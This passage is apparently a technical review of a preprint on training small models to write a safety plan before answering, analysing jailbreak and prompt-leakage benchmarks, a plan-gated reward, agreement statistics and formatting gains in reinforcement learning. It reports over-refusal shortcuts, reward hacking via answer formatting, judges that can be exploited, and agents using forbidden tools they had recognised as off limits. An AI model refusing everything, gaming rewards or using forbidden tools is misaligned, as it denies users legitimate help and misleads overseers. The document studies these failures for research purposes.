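The work of Zhang, Loye and colleagues is closest to the safety setting. They count a response as having reasoning-answer inconsistency if its reasoning concludes that the model should refuse but its answer contains unsafe content, or if its reasoning treats the request as acceptable but its answer refuses without justification. OpenAI's o3 judges the responses, under instructions that a refusal in one part of an answer does not cancel harmful content in another. This settles the hard case of an answer that refuses and then complies. Inconsistency is one of five faults they looked for in the responses of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, to harmful requests. Removing every response with any of the five would have left only 6.6% of the data.

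| Measure | Text before the answer | How the match is decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | JSON plan | Program reads the action, rules classify the answer | 0.80 for the main model |
| Action consistency | Prose plan | Extractor reads the action before the comparison | 0.68 |
| Judged consistency rate | Chain of thought | GPT-4o-mini reads both texts | 79.7–87.5% |
| Draft-answer consistency | Draft with an edited conclusion | Qwen2.5-Instruct extracts the conclusion | 13.4–81.8% |
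| Reasoning-answer inconsistency | Reasoning about a harmful request | o3 reads both texts | 6.6% of responses free of all five faults |

A judge that reads both texts can handle reasoning that has no clear conclusion, but the answer can influence how it interprets ambiguous reasoning. PAC avoids this because the program reads the action from a fixed field, whatever the answer contains.

### Agreement by chance

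Even a perfect classifier would leave PAC hard to interpret, because plans and answers can match by luck. In the main evaluation by Jampani and colleagues, 600 of the 900 prompts call for refusing or deflecting. Suppose a model plans to refuse two thirds of the time and actually refuses two thirds of the time, but the answers have no connection to the plans. Counting a deflection as a refusal, the two would still agree in

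$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 0.56$$

of outputs. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With $p_e = 5/9$, a PAC of 0.652 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.22, and a PAC of 0.801 to about 0.55. These values are only illustrative, because Jampani and colleagues don't report how often their models planned each action.

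The missing distribution matters a great deal, as two invented models show. Each writes 900 plans and answers and has a PAC of 0.80.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Planned to refuse, refused | 510 | 720 |
| Planned to refuse, answered | 90 | 90 |
| Planned to answer, refused | 90 | 90 |
| Planned to answer, answered | 210 | 0 |
| PAC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.56 | 0.82 |
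| Cohen's kappa | 0.55 | −0.11 |

Model B refuses so often that chance alone would produce more agreement between plan and answer than it achieves, and it never answers when it planned to. A model that always plans to refuse and always refuses would score even higher on PAC, with a perfect 1, but its kappa would be undefined because the agreement expected by chance is also 1.

Glass and Miron's data show the same effect. On a sample with similar numbers of compliant and noncompliant examples, their unanimous labels agreed with human labels 92.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.840. When they reweighted the sample to match the full corpus, where nearly all responses are compliant, agreement rose to 97.2% but kappa fell to 0.439.

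Readers could calculate PAC, kappa and how often the model followed each kind of plan if papers published the number of outputs for each combination of planned action and answer type. Kappa corrects only for how often each action occurs, not for agreement that arises because the model derived both plan and answer from the prompt.

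## What did the experiment that introduced these scores find?

Jampani and colleagues designed the scores to test their claim that a model becomes both safer and more useful when training gives a safe answer a high reward only if the plan was also right. Their main experiment compares FAITHGATE, a reward built on this rule, with an ordinary weighted sum of the same component rewards.

### Models and prompts

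Jampani and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which have about 1.5 and 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used the smaller model to test what each stage of training adds and the larger one to compare the rewards. To fit all the training on one graphics card with 32 GB of memory, they compressed the models to 4 bits per parameter and used LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added parameters.

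| Prompts | Benign | Jailbreak | Leakage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 825 | 450 | 225 | 1,500 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 400 | about 400 | about 200 | 1,000 |
| Test | 300 | 300 | 300 | 900 |

The jailbreak prompts for fine-tuning include role play, false claims of authority and machine-generated suffixes, but the largest group (209 of 450) comes from a safety benchmark that the preprint doesn't name. The benign test prompts come from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations.

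The jailbreak test prompts come from *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of 939 risky questions collected with the help of GPT-4. They are milder than their name suggests, because most ask for something risky without any trick to get around safety training. A safe response can refuse, dispute the question's premise, or give general advice with a disclaimer. Three annotators judged the responses of six chatbots of the time and found between 0.3% and 9.1% of each chatbot's responses harmful.

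On 300 of these questions, the untuned 3B model has an attack success rate (ASR) of 63.0%. Part of the difference may be real, because small models often fail to refuse harmful requests. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 models with at most 5 billion parameters and found that 37.3% gave harmful answers to more than half of direct harmful requests. But the scoring may also be stricter. The preprint's judge rates the risk of each answer from 0 to 10, and Jampani and colleagues don't give the cut-off for a successful attack. If the cut-off was low enough to count cautious advice as a success, some of the improvement after training would come from replacing cautious advice with refusals.

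The threat labels have a similar weakness. Some *Do-Not-Answer* questions are borderline, such as a request for help interpreting blood test results. If every question from the dataset counts as "jailbreak", a model that labels this one "benign" and answers it carefully gets a threat accuracy (PAA) of 0.

### The weighted-sum reward

Both rewards start from five components, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

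- $R_\text{safe}$ is high if the model refuses a harmful prompt or answers a benign one.
- $R_\text{leak}$ is high if the answer doesn't reveal protected text.
- $R_\text{plan}$ is high if the plan has the right structure, threat label and action.
- $R_\text{util}$ is high if the model is helpful on benign prompts, and falls if it refuses them.
- $R_\text{format}$ is high if the output has the required tags and the plan parses.

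The weighted-sum reward adds them up:

$$R_\text{sum} = w_1R_\text{safe} + w_2R_\text{leak} + w_3R_\text{plan} + w_4R_\text{util} + w_5R_\text{format}.$$

This reward penalizes a wrong plan very little. Suppose a user asks for weapon instructions and the model refuses, but its plan labels the threat "leakage". The wrong label can reduce only $R_\text{plan}$, and the model still gets full credit for the refusal. As long as it refuses, the model therefore has little incentive to learn the difference between kinds of threat.

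### The FAITHGATE reward

FAITHGATE adds a term, the gate, whose value depends on the plan and the answer together. The table's examples are again responses to a request for weapon instructions.

| Plan | Answer | Gate value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Safe | +2.0 | Plans "jailbreak" and "refuse", then refuses |
| Wrong | Safe | −0.5 | Plans "leakage" and "refuse", then refuses |
| Correct | Unsafe | −2.0 | Plans "jailbreak" and "refuse", then gives instructions |
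| Wrong | Unsafe | 0 | Plans "benign" and "answer", then gives instructions |
| Malformed | Either | 0 | Writes broken JSON, then refuses or gives instructions |

The harshest penalty is for an output that identifies the threat, commits to refusing and then complies. If $g$ is the gate value, the full reward is

$$R_\text{gate} = g + \lambda_\text{safe}R_\text{safe} + \lambda_\text{leak}R_\text{leak} + \lambda_\text{plan}R_\text{plan} + \lambda_\text{util}R_\text{util} + \lambda_\text{fmt}R_\text{format},$$

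where each $\lambda$ is a fixed weight.

The gate is ambiguous for benign prompts because the preprint doesn't specify whether an unnecessary refusal counts as a safe answer. If it does, a refusal after a plan of "jailbreak" and "refuse" gets −0.5, which fits the stated aim of discouraging over-refusal, but a refusal after a correct plan of "benign" and "answer" gets +2.0, the highest possible value. If it doesn't, the first refusal gets 0 and the second gets −2.0. This second reading is more sensible because $R_\text{safe}$ also rewards answering benign prompts, but it means the −0.5 penalty never applies to an over-refusal.

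### Does the gate rank outputs as intended?

Jampani and colleagues say they chose the constants so that a safe answer with a correct plan would rank first, followed by a safe answer with a wrong plan, then a malformed output, and finally an unsafe answer. The printed gate doesn't produce this order. A safe answer with a wrong plan gets −0.5, while a malformed plan and an unsafe answer with a wrong plan both get 0.

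The difference of half a point could matter a great deal, because GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used here, rescales the rewards within each group of eight outputs. If every plan in a group is wrong, and four outputs refuse a harmful request while the other four comply, the gate alone gives an average reward of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The refusals then have an advantage of −1 and the harmful answers +1, so training would make the harmful answers more likely.

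The problem is smaller when a group contains some outputs with a correct plan and a safe answer. If two outputs get +2.0, three get −0.5 and three get 0, their advantages are about +1.7, −0.8 and −0.3. Training then makes the two best outputs more likely and the others less likely, but it still discourages refusing with a wrong plan more than complying with one.

The other reward terms could restore the intended order. If two outputs have the same wrong plan, but one refuses a harmful request and the other complies, the refusal scores up to $\lambda_\text{safe}$ more, so it ranks higher if $\lambda_\text{safe}$ is above 0.5. For leakage prompts, $\lambda_\text{leak}$ helps too. A refusal with a well-formed but wrong plan also has to outrank the same refusal with a malformed plan, so it must get over 0.5 more credit from $R_\text{format}$ and $R_\text{plan}$. Both conditions would hold if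 every weight were 1, but neither would if every weight were 0.2. The intended order also puts malformed outputs above unsafe answers, which even weights of 1 wouldn't guarantee. A harmful answer after a well-formed but wrong plan could score as high as a refusal after a malformed plan, because credit for the format and parts of the plan would offset the missing safety credit. Preventing this requires a $\lambda_\text{safe}$ large enough to outweigh that credit.

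The values of the weights are unknown because the formula gives only symbols and the preprint's list of training settings omits them. Jampani and colleagues write that the gate mainly determines the order of these cases, which is hard to reconcile with an order that depends on the other terms.

A large $\lambda_\text{safe}$ also conflicts with the paper's description of the method, in which the reward for a safe answer is available only when the plan is correct. The full reward includes $\lambda_\text{safe}R_\text{safe}$ whether the plan is correct or not, so FAITHGATE gives a bonus for getting both parts right but still gives some reward to safe answers with wrong plans.

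### Results for the 3B model

The table gives the results for all six versions of the 3B model. The versions in the last four rows were fine-tuned and then trained with reinforcement learning on the same 1,000 prompts. Lower is better for the rates of successful attacks (ASR), leaks (LSR) and over-refusals (ORR), and higher is better for the plan scores.

| Version | ASR | LSR | ORR | PAA | PAC | PS |
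|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.6300 | 0.0530 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.2670 | 0.0130 | 0.1000 | 0.5600 | 0.6200 | 0.6400 |
| Answer only, no plan | 0.2050 | 0.0090 | 0.1560 | – | – | – |
| Prose rationale | 0.1890 | 0.0088 | 0.0980 | – | 0.6810* | 0.7120* |
| JSON plan, weighted sum | 0.2400 | 0.0100 | 0.1100 | 0.5800 | 0.6520 | 0.6330 |
| JSON plan, FAITHGATE | 0.1155 | 0.0036 | 0.0197 | 0.7219 | 0.8013 | 0.8281 |

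*Action consistency and stable extractability, the counterparts for prose plans.

FAITHGATE had the best result on every measure except over-refusal rate (ORR), where the untuned model did better, refusing only 1% of benign prompts. Successful attacks fell from 72 of 300 with the weighted sum to about 35 with FAITHGATE, over-refusals from 33 to about 6, and leaks from 3 to about 1. Jampani and colleagues take the improvement across all six scores as evidence that the model stopped relying on safe shortcuts.

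The weighted-sum model is a weak baseline. It scores almost the same as the fine-tuned model it started from, and its ASR is higher than that of the versions with no plan or a prose plan. So a JSON plan doesn't make a model safer by itself. Either the gate made the difference, or the weighted sum had poorly chosen weights. Jampani and colleagues tried six settings of the gate but report only one weighted-sum run and no search over its weights.

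The prose version also had a different reward, and the preprint reports no prose model trained with a gate. Such a model would show whether the gains require a JSON plan or only a reward that depends on getting the plan right.

### How reliable is the difference?

The FAITHGATE row is an average over three training runs with different random seeds, and its ASR has a standard deviation of 0.0157 across the runs. Jampani and colleagues tested each score against the weighted-sum model with a one-sided t-test and report p-values of 0.0026 for ASR and 0.0306 for LSR. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.

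This test treats the weighted-sum score as an exact value, although it comes from a single run that would also vary with the seed. If $b$ is the baseline's score, $\bar{x}$ is the average of the three FAITHGATE runs and $s$ is their standard deviation, the published test uses

$$t = \frac{b - \bar{x}}{s/\sqrt{3}}.$$

If the baseline varies as much from seed to seed as FAITHGATE does, the denominator should be $s\sqrt{1 + 1/3}$, which is twice as large. Recalculating from the published figures raises the p-value to about 0.01 for ASR and about 0.10 for LSR, while the other four stay at about 0.01 or below. The reductions in attacks and over-refusals are therefore unlikely to be seed noise, but the evidence for a reduction in leaks is weak. A harder set of leakage prompts would help more than extra seeds, because there were only 3 leaks in one model and about 1 in the other.

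Some of the published leakage rates are also puzzling. One FAITHGATE run has an LSR of 0.0010, but a single leak among 300 prompts would give 0.0033. Averaging over several outputs per prompt could produce the lower figure, but the preprint doesn't describe any such averaging.

### The stages of training at 1.5B

| Stage | ASR | LSR | ORR | PAA | PAC | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.5567 | 0.0600 | 0.0767 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
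| Fine-tuned | 0.3079 | 0.0333 | 0.1167 | 0.9268 | 0.8497 | 0.9792 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.2700 | 0.0167 | 0.1100 | 0.9213 | 0.8636 | 0.9750 |

Most of the change came from fine-tuning, which taught the plan format and nearly halved ASR but increased over-refusal. Reinforcement learning then reduced leaks from 10 to 5 of 300 prompts and changed the other scores only slightly. It isn't clear that this stage tested FAITHGATE, because the table labels it only "RL" and an appendix lists the reward variant among the main differences between the 1.5B and 3B experiments.

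Jampani and colleagues conclude from the high score for syntactic plan validity (PS) that writing the format "is not the hard part". That is true of the 1.5B model, which had a PS of 0.979 after fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned 3B model reached only 0.640, so more than a third of its plans were malformed. Jampani and colleagues don't explain why the larger model learned the format so much less well from similar training. Even after FAITHGATE, the 3B model's PS and PAA are lower than those of the fine-tuned 1.5B model, although its answers are much safer.

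They suggest that over-refusal fell much further at 3B because larger models are better at separating harmless requests from attacks. But the two experiments also seem to differ in their rewards, and Wang, He and colleagues found that vulnerability among small models depended more on the details of training than on size. Both are reasons not to attribute the difference to size alone.

The tables also give inconsistent results for the 1.5B model. In the main table, reinforcement learning lowers PAA by 0.0055 and PS by 0.0042. An appendix table described as derived from the same figures lists drops of 0.0435 and 0.0125, which would put the final PAA at about 0.883. Another appendix table marks the model as missing a PAA target of 0.90, which fits 0.883 but not the 0.9213 in the main table. The two appendix tables may contain results from an earlier version of the experiment. The discrepancy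 doesn't affect the 3B comparison, but it makes the effect of reinforcement learning on the smaller model's threat labels uncertain.

### Shorter plans, larger models and a harder test

Jampani and colleagues also trained 3B models with shorter plans, using one seed for each.

| Plan | PAA | PS |
|---|---|---|
| Threat only | 0.6760 | 0.7930 |
| Threat and action | 0.7090 | 0.8010 |
| Full plan | 0.7219 | 0.8281 |

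The paper reports that the full plan also gives the best balance between resisting attacks and answering benign prompts. Adding the constraints and trust boundary improves PAA by only 0.013, less than the standard deviation of 0.018 across the three FAITHGATE seeds, so these scores are weak evidence that the two fields help the model recognise threats.

Single runs with FAITHGATE on two larger models gave slightly better results than the 3B average.

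| Score | Qwen-3-4B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 0.1020 | 0.0870 |
| LSR | 0.0030 | 0.0021 |
| ORR | 0.0160 | 0.0130 |
| PAA | 0.7460 | 0.7710 |
| PAC | 0.8170 | 0.8360 |
| PS | 0.8440 | 0.8610 |

Without scores for the untuned models, or for versions trained with another reward, we can't tell how much FAITHGATE improved them. The untuned 7B model may already have been fairly safe. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that untuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded safely to 94.8% of the direct requests in AdvBench, another set of harmful prompts. That is an ASR of 5.2%, compared with 8.7% for the model trained with FAITHGATE. The prompts and judges differ, so this doesn't show that training made the model worse.

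A separate test of 180 prompts combined jailbreaks, paraphrased attempts to extract hidden text, and harmless questions about security. The harmless questions are useful because the ordinary conversations in the main test set give a model little reason to refuse. Jampani and colleagues report that the methods ranked in the same order as in the main test, with an LSR of 0.0210 for the weighted sum, 0.0180 for the answer-only version and 0.0090 for FAITHGATE. Even if all 180 prompts had tested leakage, the weighted sum would have produced only about two more leaks than FAITHGATE.

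### How much do the gate values matter?

Jampani and colleagues trained the 3B model with six settings of the gate to test whether the result depends on the exact constants. For comparison, the weighted-sum model has an ASR of 0.2400 and an ORR of 0.1100.

| Correct plan, safe answer | Wrong plan, safe answer | Correct plan, unsafe answer | ASR | ORR | LSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | −0.25 | −1.0 | 0.2460 | 0.0680 | 0.0098 |
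| +1.0 | −0.50 | −2.0 | 0.1290 | 0.0300 | 0.0046 |
| +2.0 | −0.25 | −2.0 | 0.1210 | 0.0250 | 0.0040 |
| +2.0 | −0.50 | −2.0 | 0.1155 | 0.0197 | 0.0036 |
| +2.0 | −1.00 | −2.5 | 0.1180 | 0.0210 | 0.0038 |
| +3.0 | −0.50 | −3.0 | 0.1280 | 0.0240 | 0.0048 |

Five of the six settings gave similar results, and all six reduced over-refusal. But with the smallest constants, the attack success rate was no better than with the weighted sum. The preprint describes each row as a single run, yet the default setting's scores are identical to the three-seed averages.

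The constants in the first row are exactly half the default ones. GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, so halving every reward would leave the advantages unchanged. If the gate were the only reward term, the two settings should therefore have given the same result apart from random variation. Yet ASR was more than twice as high with the halved constants. Unless that single run was a fluke, the result depends on how large the gate is relative to the other reward terms, which is determined by the unpublished $\lambda$ weights. Someone repeating the experiment with the published constants but different weights could get a quite different ASR.

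The sweep also provides little evidence about the effect of penalizing a safe answer with a wrong plan, which is the most distinctive part of the method. Changing the penalty from −0.25 to −0.50, with the other two constants fixed, changed ASR by about half a percentage point, less than the variation between seeds. No setting removed the penalty, so the bonus for a correct plan and a safe answer may be enough to produce the gains.

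### What the experiment leaves untested

The checks that score the trained models are largely the ones that rewarded them during training. $R_\text{plan}$ depends on the threat label that PAA measures, $R_\text{format}$ on the tags and JSON that PS measures, and $R_\text{leak}$ on the same series of leakage detectors as LSR. Jampani and colleagues kept the judge's instructions and thresholds fixed so that any difference in scores would come from the models. However, a model could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, and this would then appear as an improvement in the test scores. Their small audit of the judge left the ranking of the models unchanged, though.

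The constructed example conversations only illustrate recurring types of failure, so they don't provide an independent check either. Jampani and colleagues also say that FAITHGATE most clearly reduces wrong actions on borderline prompts and mismatches between plan and answer, but they don't publish counts for each type of failure. According to their error analysis, the hardest remaining problems are confusing one threat with another and revealing hidden text by paraphrasing it.

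The researchers acknowledge several of these limits. Their checks are simple and inherit any mistakes in the benchmark labels, the main comparison covers only small models, and the judge may be less reliable on new kinds of prompts. They present the method as one layer of protection alongside external guard models. They list published results for several guards but didn't run any of them on the same models and prompts.

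The experiment also tests only single-message attacks, not attackers who adapt over a conversation, have access to the model's parameters, or hide instructions in documents and tool outputs. Conversations are a particular concern for training-based defences. Wang, He and colleagues found that adversarial training made small models more resistant to attacks like those in the training data but generalised poorly to attacks that begin harmlessly and escalate over several turns.

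## How do the scores tell a safe shortcut from a formatting gain?

The scores of a plan-then-answer model can improve for reasons that have little to do with better judgement. The model might take a safe shortcut, giving an answer that scores as safe without identifying the prompt correctly. The simplest such shortcut is to refuse every prompt. The improvement might also be a formatting gain, where better-formed output raises the scores without better decisions.

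Jampani and colleagues argue that neither a safe shortcut nor a formatting gain explains the results of FAITHGATE, their plan-dependent reward. They reason that if training had only taught the model to write cleaner JSON, syntactic plan validity (PS) would have risen without comparable improvements in attack success (ASR), over-refusal (ORR) and plan-answer consistency (PAC). But all six scores were better than the weighted-sum model's. They point out that the largest relative changes were in the scores used to detect shortcuts, with ORR falling by 82% and ASR by 52%, while PS rose by 31%.

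Those percentages exaggerate the contrast, because a change looks larger as a percentage of a small failure rate than as a percentage of a success rate above one half. If we measure plan formatting by its failures too, malformed plans fell from 36.7% of outputs to 17.2%. That is a 53% drop, about the same as the drop in successful attacks. PS also rose more than either of the other two plan scores, as we would expect from a formatting gain.

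### Four patterns

Each kind of change leaves a different pattern in the scores. The table compares a model's scores before and after training, on the assumption that only one thing changed.

| What training changed | PS | PAA | PAC | ASR and LSR | ORR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything, with plans to match | Same | Falls | Same or rises | Fall | Rises |
| Cleaner format only | Rises | Same or rises | Same or rises | Same | Same |
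| Better plans that the answers ignore | Same | Rises | Falls | Same | Same |
| Better decisions, carried out | Same | Rises | Same or rises | Fall | Falls |

PAC falls when a model's plans improve but its answers don't, because the old plans matched those answers. For example, a model that used to plan "answer" for a weapon request and then comply becomes inconsistent if it now plans "refuse" but still complies. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a similar mismatch between judgment and action in agents that could choose between permitted and forbidden tools. On average, the models identified forbidden tools as off limits more than 99% of the time, yet they often used them anyway.

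The FAITHGATE results fit the last row in every column except PS, which rose substantially, so the format improved and something else did too. Jampani and colleagues' argument therefore holds against the claim that only the formatting changed. It is weaker against a mix of changes, because all six scores could still improve if training produced cleaner plans and better answers but threat labels no more accurate than before.

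### A model that refuses everything

Suppose a model writes the same plan for all 900 test prompts, with the threat "jailbreak" and the action "refuse", and then refuses. Every plan parses and every answer matches its plan, so PS and PAC are both 1. No attack or leak succeeds, so ASR and LSR are both 0. The threat label is right only for the 300 jailbreak prompts, so threat accuracy (PAA) is 1/3. The model also refuses all 300 benign prompts, so ORR is 1.

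The table sets this model beside three others, also invented.

| Model | PS | PAC | PAA | ASR | LSR | ORR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes "jailbreak" and refuses | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always writes "benign" and complies | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Labels every prompt correctly, but always plans to refuse and does | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Calls every threat "jailbreak", and otherwise makes no mistakes | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

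PS and PAC are perfect in all four rows, so you also need PAA and ORR to detect a shortcut. You need both because PAA doesn't detect a model that labels every prompt correctly but refuses anyway, and ORR doesn't detect one that can't tell a leakage request from a jailbreak. The second model would not harm its users, but its PAA is 0.67, below FAITHGATE's 0.72.

PAA also depends on the mix of prompts. For a model that always writes "jailbreak", PAA equals the share of jailbreak prompts in the test, which is 0.33 here and about 0.40 on the prompts used for reinforcement learning. It would be 1 on a test made up only of jailbreaks. PAA also changes little when a model takes the shortcut on only some prompts. If an otherwise perfect model mistook 33 benign prompts for jailbreaks and refused them, ORR would rise from 0 to 0.11, but PAA would fall only from 1 to 0.963.

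Even a high PAA may reflect a shortcut, because the three kinds of test prompt come from different sources. A model could learn to tell them apart by topic or wording without judging what the user intends. This concern is worth taking seriously because nearly all the models tested in *PropensityBench* were more willing to use a dangerous tool when its name sounded harmless. To counter the shortcut, Jampani and colleagues included security-related questions among the benign training prompts. They also included some in their separate test of 180 prompts, but reported no PAA for that test.

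### Over-refusal as a shortcut

Real models rarely refuse everything, but training can make them more cautious with both harmful and benign prompts. Jampani and colleagues see this in the version of their 3B model trained on answers without plans. Compared with the fine-tuned model it started from, it allowed about 19 fewer successful attacks out of 300 and refused about 17 more benign prompts out of 300.

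A simple measure that a blanket refusal can't improve is

$$\text{separation} = 1 - \text{ASR} - \text{ORR}.$$

Separation is 0 for a model that refuses everything or complies with everything, and 1 for a model that makes no mistakes on either kind of prompt. It resembles the harm gap from *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, except that it credits any safe answer to a harmful prompt, not only a refusal. Calculated from the published scores, separation was 0.63 for the fine-tuned model, 0.64 for the answer-only version, 0.65 for the weighted sum, 0.71 for the prose version and 0.86 for FAITHGATE.

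By this measure, answer-only training achieved almost nothing beyond a shift towards caution, though the extra refusals fell more often on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. If the model had refused a random share $r$ of all prompts in addition to those it already refused, ASR and separation would both have fallen to $(1-r)$ times their old values. Lowering ASR from 26.7% to 20.5% in this way would take an $r$ of about 0.23 and would raise ORR from 10% to about 31%, but ORR rose only to 15.6%.

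Fine-tuning also made the 1.5B model refuse more benign prompts, and Jampani and colleagues conclude that some of the early gain in safety came from conservative refusals. They say the plans make this failure directly detectable, but the published evidence for it is the rise in ORR, which can be measured without plans. The plans would add evidence if the preprint reported which labels preceded those refusals, because the labels would show how many came from misreading the prompt.

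Some safe shortcuts leave ORR low. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) tested models on harmful requests spread over several images. It compared two models with versions that had extra training in reasoning, and found that better understanding of the prompts was associated with a higher attack success rate. Some models apparently scored as safe because they hadn't understood the request. Such a model might still answer simple harmless questions well, so ORR would not reveal the problem. PAA could reveal it if the misunderstanding also led the model to write the wrong label.

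A judge can also reward the shortcut. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as judges, argues that safety judges seem to rely on signs loosely related to safety, such as whether the model refused. An ASR from such a judge favours a model that refuses often over one that replies carefully and safely.

### What happens to malformed plans?

A malformed plan may have no readable threat label, and whether better formatting alone could raise PAA depends on how the scoring treats it. If it counts as a wrong label, then

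$$\text{PAA} = \text{PS} \times A,$$

where $A$ is the share of well-formed plans that have the correct label. A model could then raise its PAA just by closing its brackets more often. If the scoring leaves malformed plans out, PAA is equal to $A$ and better formatting doesn't raise it automatically. The same holds for PAC.

Jampani and colleagues don't say which rule they used for PAA or PAC. The untuned model's scores of 0 suggest that malformed plans count as failures, especially since the same table has a dash wherever a score doesn't apply. But the weighted-sum model's PAC is higher than its PS, which suggests otherwise. PAA and PAC may also follow different rules.

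The meaning of the rise in PAA depends on the rule. The table gives values calculated from the published scores, first for the weighted sum and then for FAITHGATE.

| Treatment of malformed plans | Correct labels among well-formed plans | Well-formed plans with correct labels among all outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 0.916 → 0.872 | 0.580 → 0.722 |
| Left out | 0.580 → 0.722 | 0.367 → 0.598 |

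If malformed plans count as wrong, the labels in well-formed plans became slightly less accurate, and the whole rise in PAA is a formatting gain. The change can be split into a part due to format and a part due to labels, with a bar for the average of the two models:

$$\Delta\text{PAA} = \Delta\text{PS}\cdot\bar{A} + \overline{\text{PS}}\cdot\Delta A = 0.1744 - 0.0325 = 0.1419.$$

Better formatting alone would have raised PAA by about 17 percentage points, but less accurate labels reduced that gain by about 3. The small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model's judgement got worse. If the weighted-sum model tended to write invalid plans on difficult prompts, its valid plans would come mostly from easy ones. Once the model learned through FAITHGATE to write valid plans for difficult prompts too, average accuracy could fall even if it judged each prompt as well as before. The fine-tuned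 model that both versions started from had an $A$ of 0.875, almost exactly the FAITHGATE value.

Among well-formed plans, the share with the correct label rose from 58% to 72%. Across all prompts, the share that received a well-formed plan with the correct label rose by 23 percentage points, of which about 13 came from better formatting and 10 from more accurate labels.

The 1.5B model is a useful comparison because its experiment was the only one where fine-tuning left almost no formatting to improve. Its PAA was slightly lower after reinforcement learning, so the labels didn't improve. This is limited evidence, since PAA was already high and this stage may not have used FAITHGATE.

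The falls in ASR and ORR are much harder to attribute to formatting, because both scores are based on the answer and not the plan. Missing tags could still affect them if the software couldn't find the answer. If it counted every unreadable output as a refusal, cleaner output would lower ORR but could only raise ASR, because harmful answers that had been hidden would now count. If it counted unreadable outputs as compliance, cleaner output would lower ASR but could only raise ORR. Formatting alone couldn't lower both scores under either rule. Both fell by more than half under FAITHGATE, so the model's answers improved, whether or not its formatting did too.

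### Formatting gains in other reinforcement learning

Researchers who train models on mathematics have measured the same effect directly. A program sets the reward by extracting the final answer from the model's text and comparing it with the correct one. A model can earn more reward by solving more problems, or by writing its answers where the program can extract them.

In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) express accuracy as the share of answers a scoring program can read multiplied by the share of readable answers that are correct, the same formula as for PAA above. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and scored the same outputs with two programs. The strict program accepted an answer only if it came after the marker "####". The lenient program used the marked answer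 if there was one and otherwise took the last number in the text.

Accuracy rose by 64.3 percentage points under the strict program, from 11.1% to 75.4%, and by 4.6 points under the lenient program. About 93% of the strict gain therefore came from closing the gap between the two programs. Two other results suggest that the marker was the cause. Rewording the prompt, with no training, raised the strict score from 11.1% to 54.4%. When Chang and colleagues rewarded correct answers whether or not they included the marker, the average strict gain over three training runs was 7.3 points instead of 62.7.

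They also asked people to judge which answer the model had committed to and whether it was right. By these judgments, the gain in this model's sample was between 2.1 and 4.8 points, depending on how unclear cases were counted. The sample was too small to establish that there was a gain, but large enough to establish that any gain was far smaller than the one on the strict score.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, applied a similar test to other groups' released models. Many maths-trained models learn to put their final answer in a box, using typesetting code that a program can easily find. On 500 science questions, the measured accuracy gain from reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-7B was 30.6 points when the scoring program read only the box. When the program also accepted answers stated in ordinary text, the gain was 9.8 points on the same outputs. On one question, the original model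 ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model gave the same answer in a box, but the box-only program marked the original model wrong.

The average reported gain across four pairs of 7B models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics was 22.5 points, but it fell to 4.0 points when one program read both kinds of answer. Lyu attributes 82% of the gain to format, or 77% when language models read the responses instead. The share depends heavily on the model and the program. It was 56% with a public program that also looks for letters in the text, and about 2% for a pair of 32B models whose untrained version already boxed nearly every answer when asked. Lyu tested outputs generated for the study, so the 82% does not apply to the gains published by the models' developers.

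The fine-tuned 3B model of Jampani and colleagues resembles the models with a large formatting gain, since more than a third of its plans were malformed. Lyu's remedy would also work here without new training. Jampani and colleagues could process the stored outputs again with a more forgiving parser that finds the threat label even when a bracket is missing. If the new results showed that the weighted-sum and FAITHGATE models chose the right label equally often, the difference in PAA would be a formatting gain.

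Rewarding format can also change how a model solves problems. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for any boxed answer, right or wrong. Its accuracy on a standard maths test rose by 13.8 points, nearly half of the 29.1 points gained from rewarding correct answers. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, and those solutions were correct much more often than the rest. Training raised that share to around 90%. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only boxed answers without any Python, the format reward stopped helping, so the original gain had come largely from writing code more often.

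Even random rewards raised this model's accuracy by 21.4 points, while models from the Llama and OLMo families often gained nothing from such rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines another possible explanation for the Qwen gains, that training helps the model retrieve test questions it had memorised. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, measured gains from starting scores that were too low, partly because of how the evaluation read the answers.

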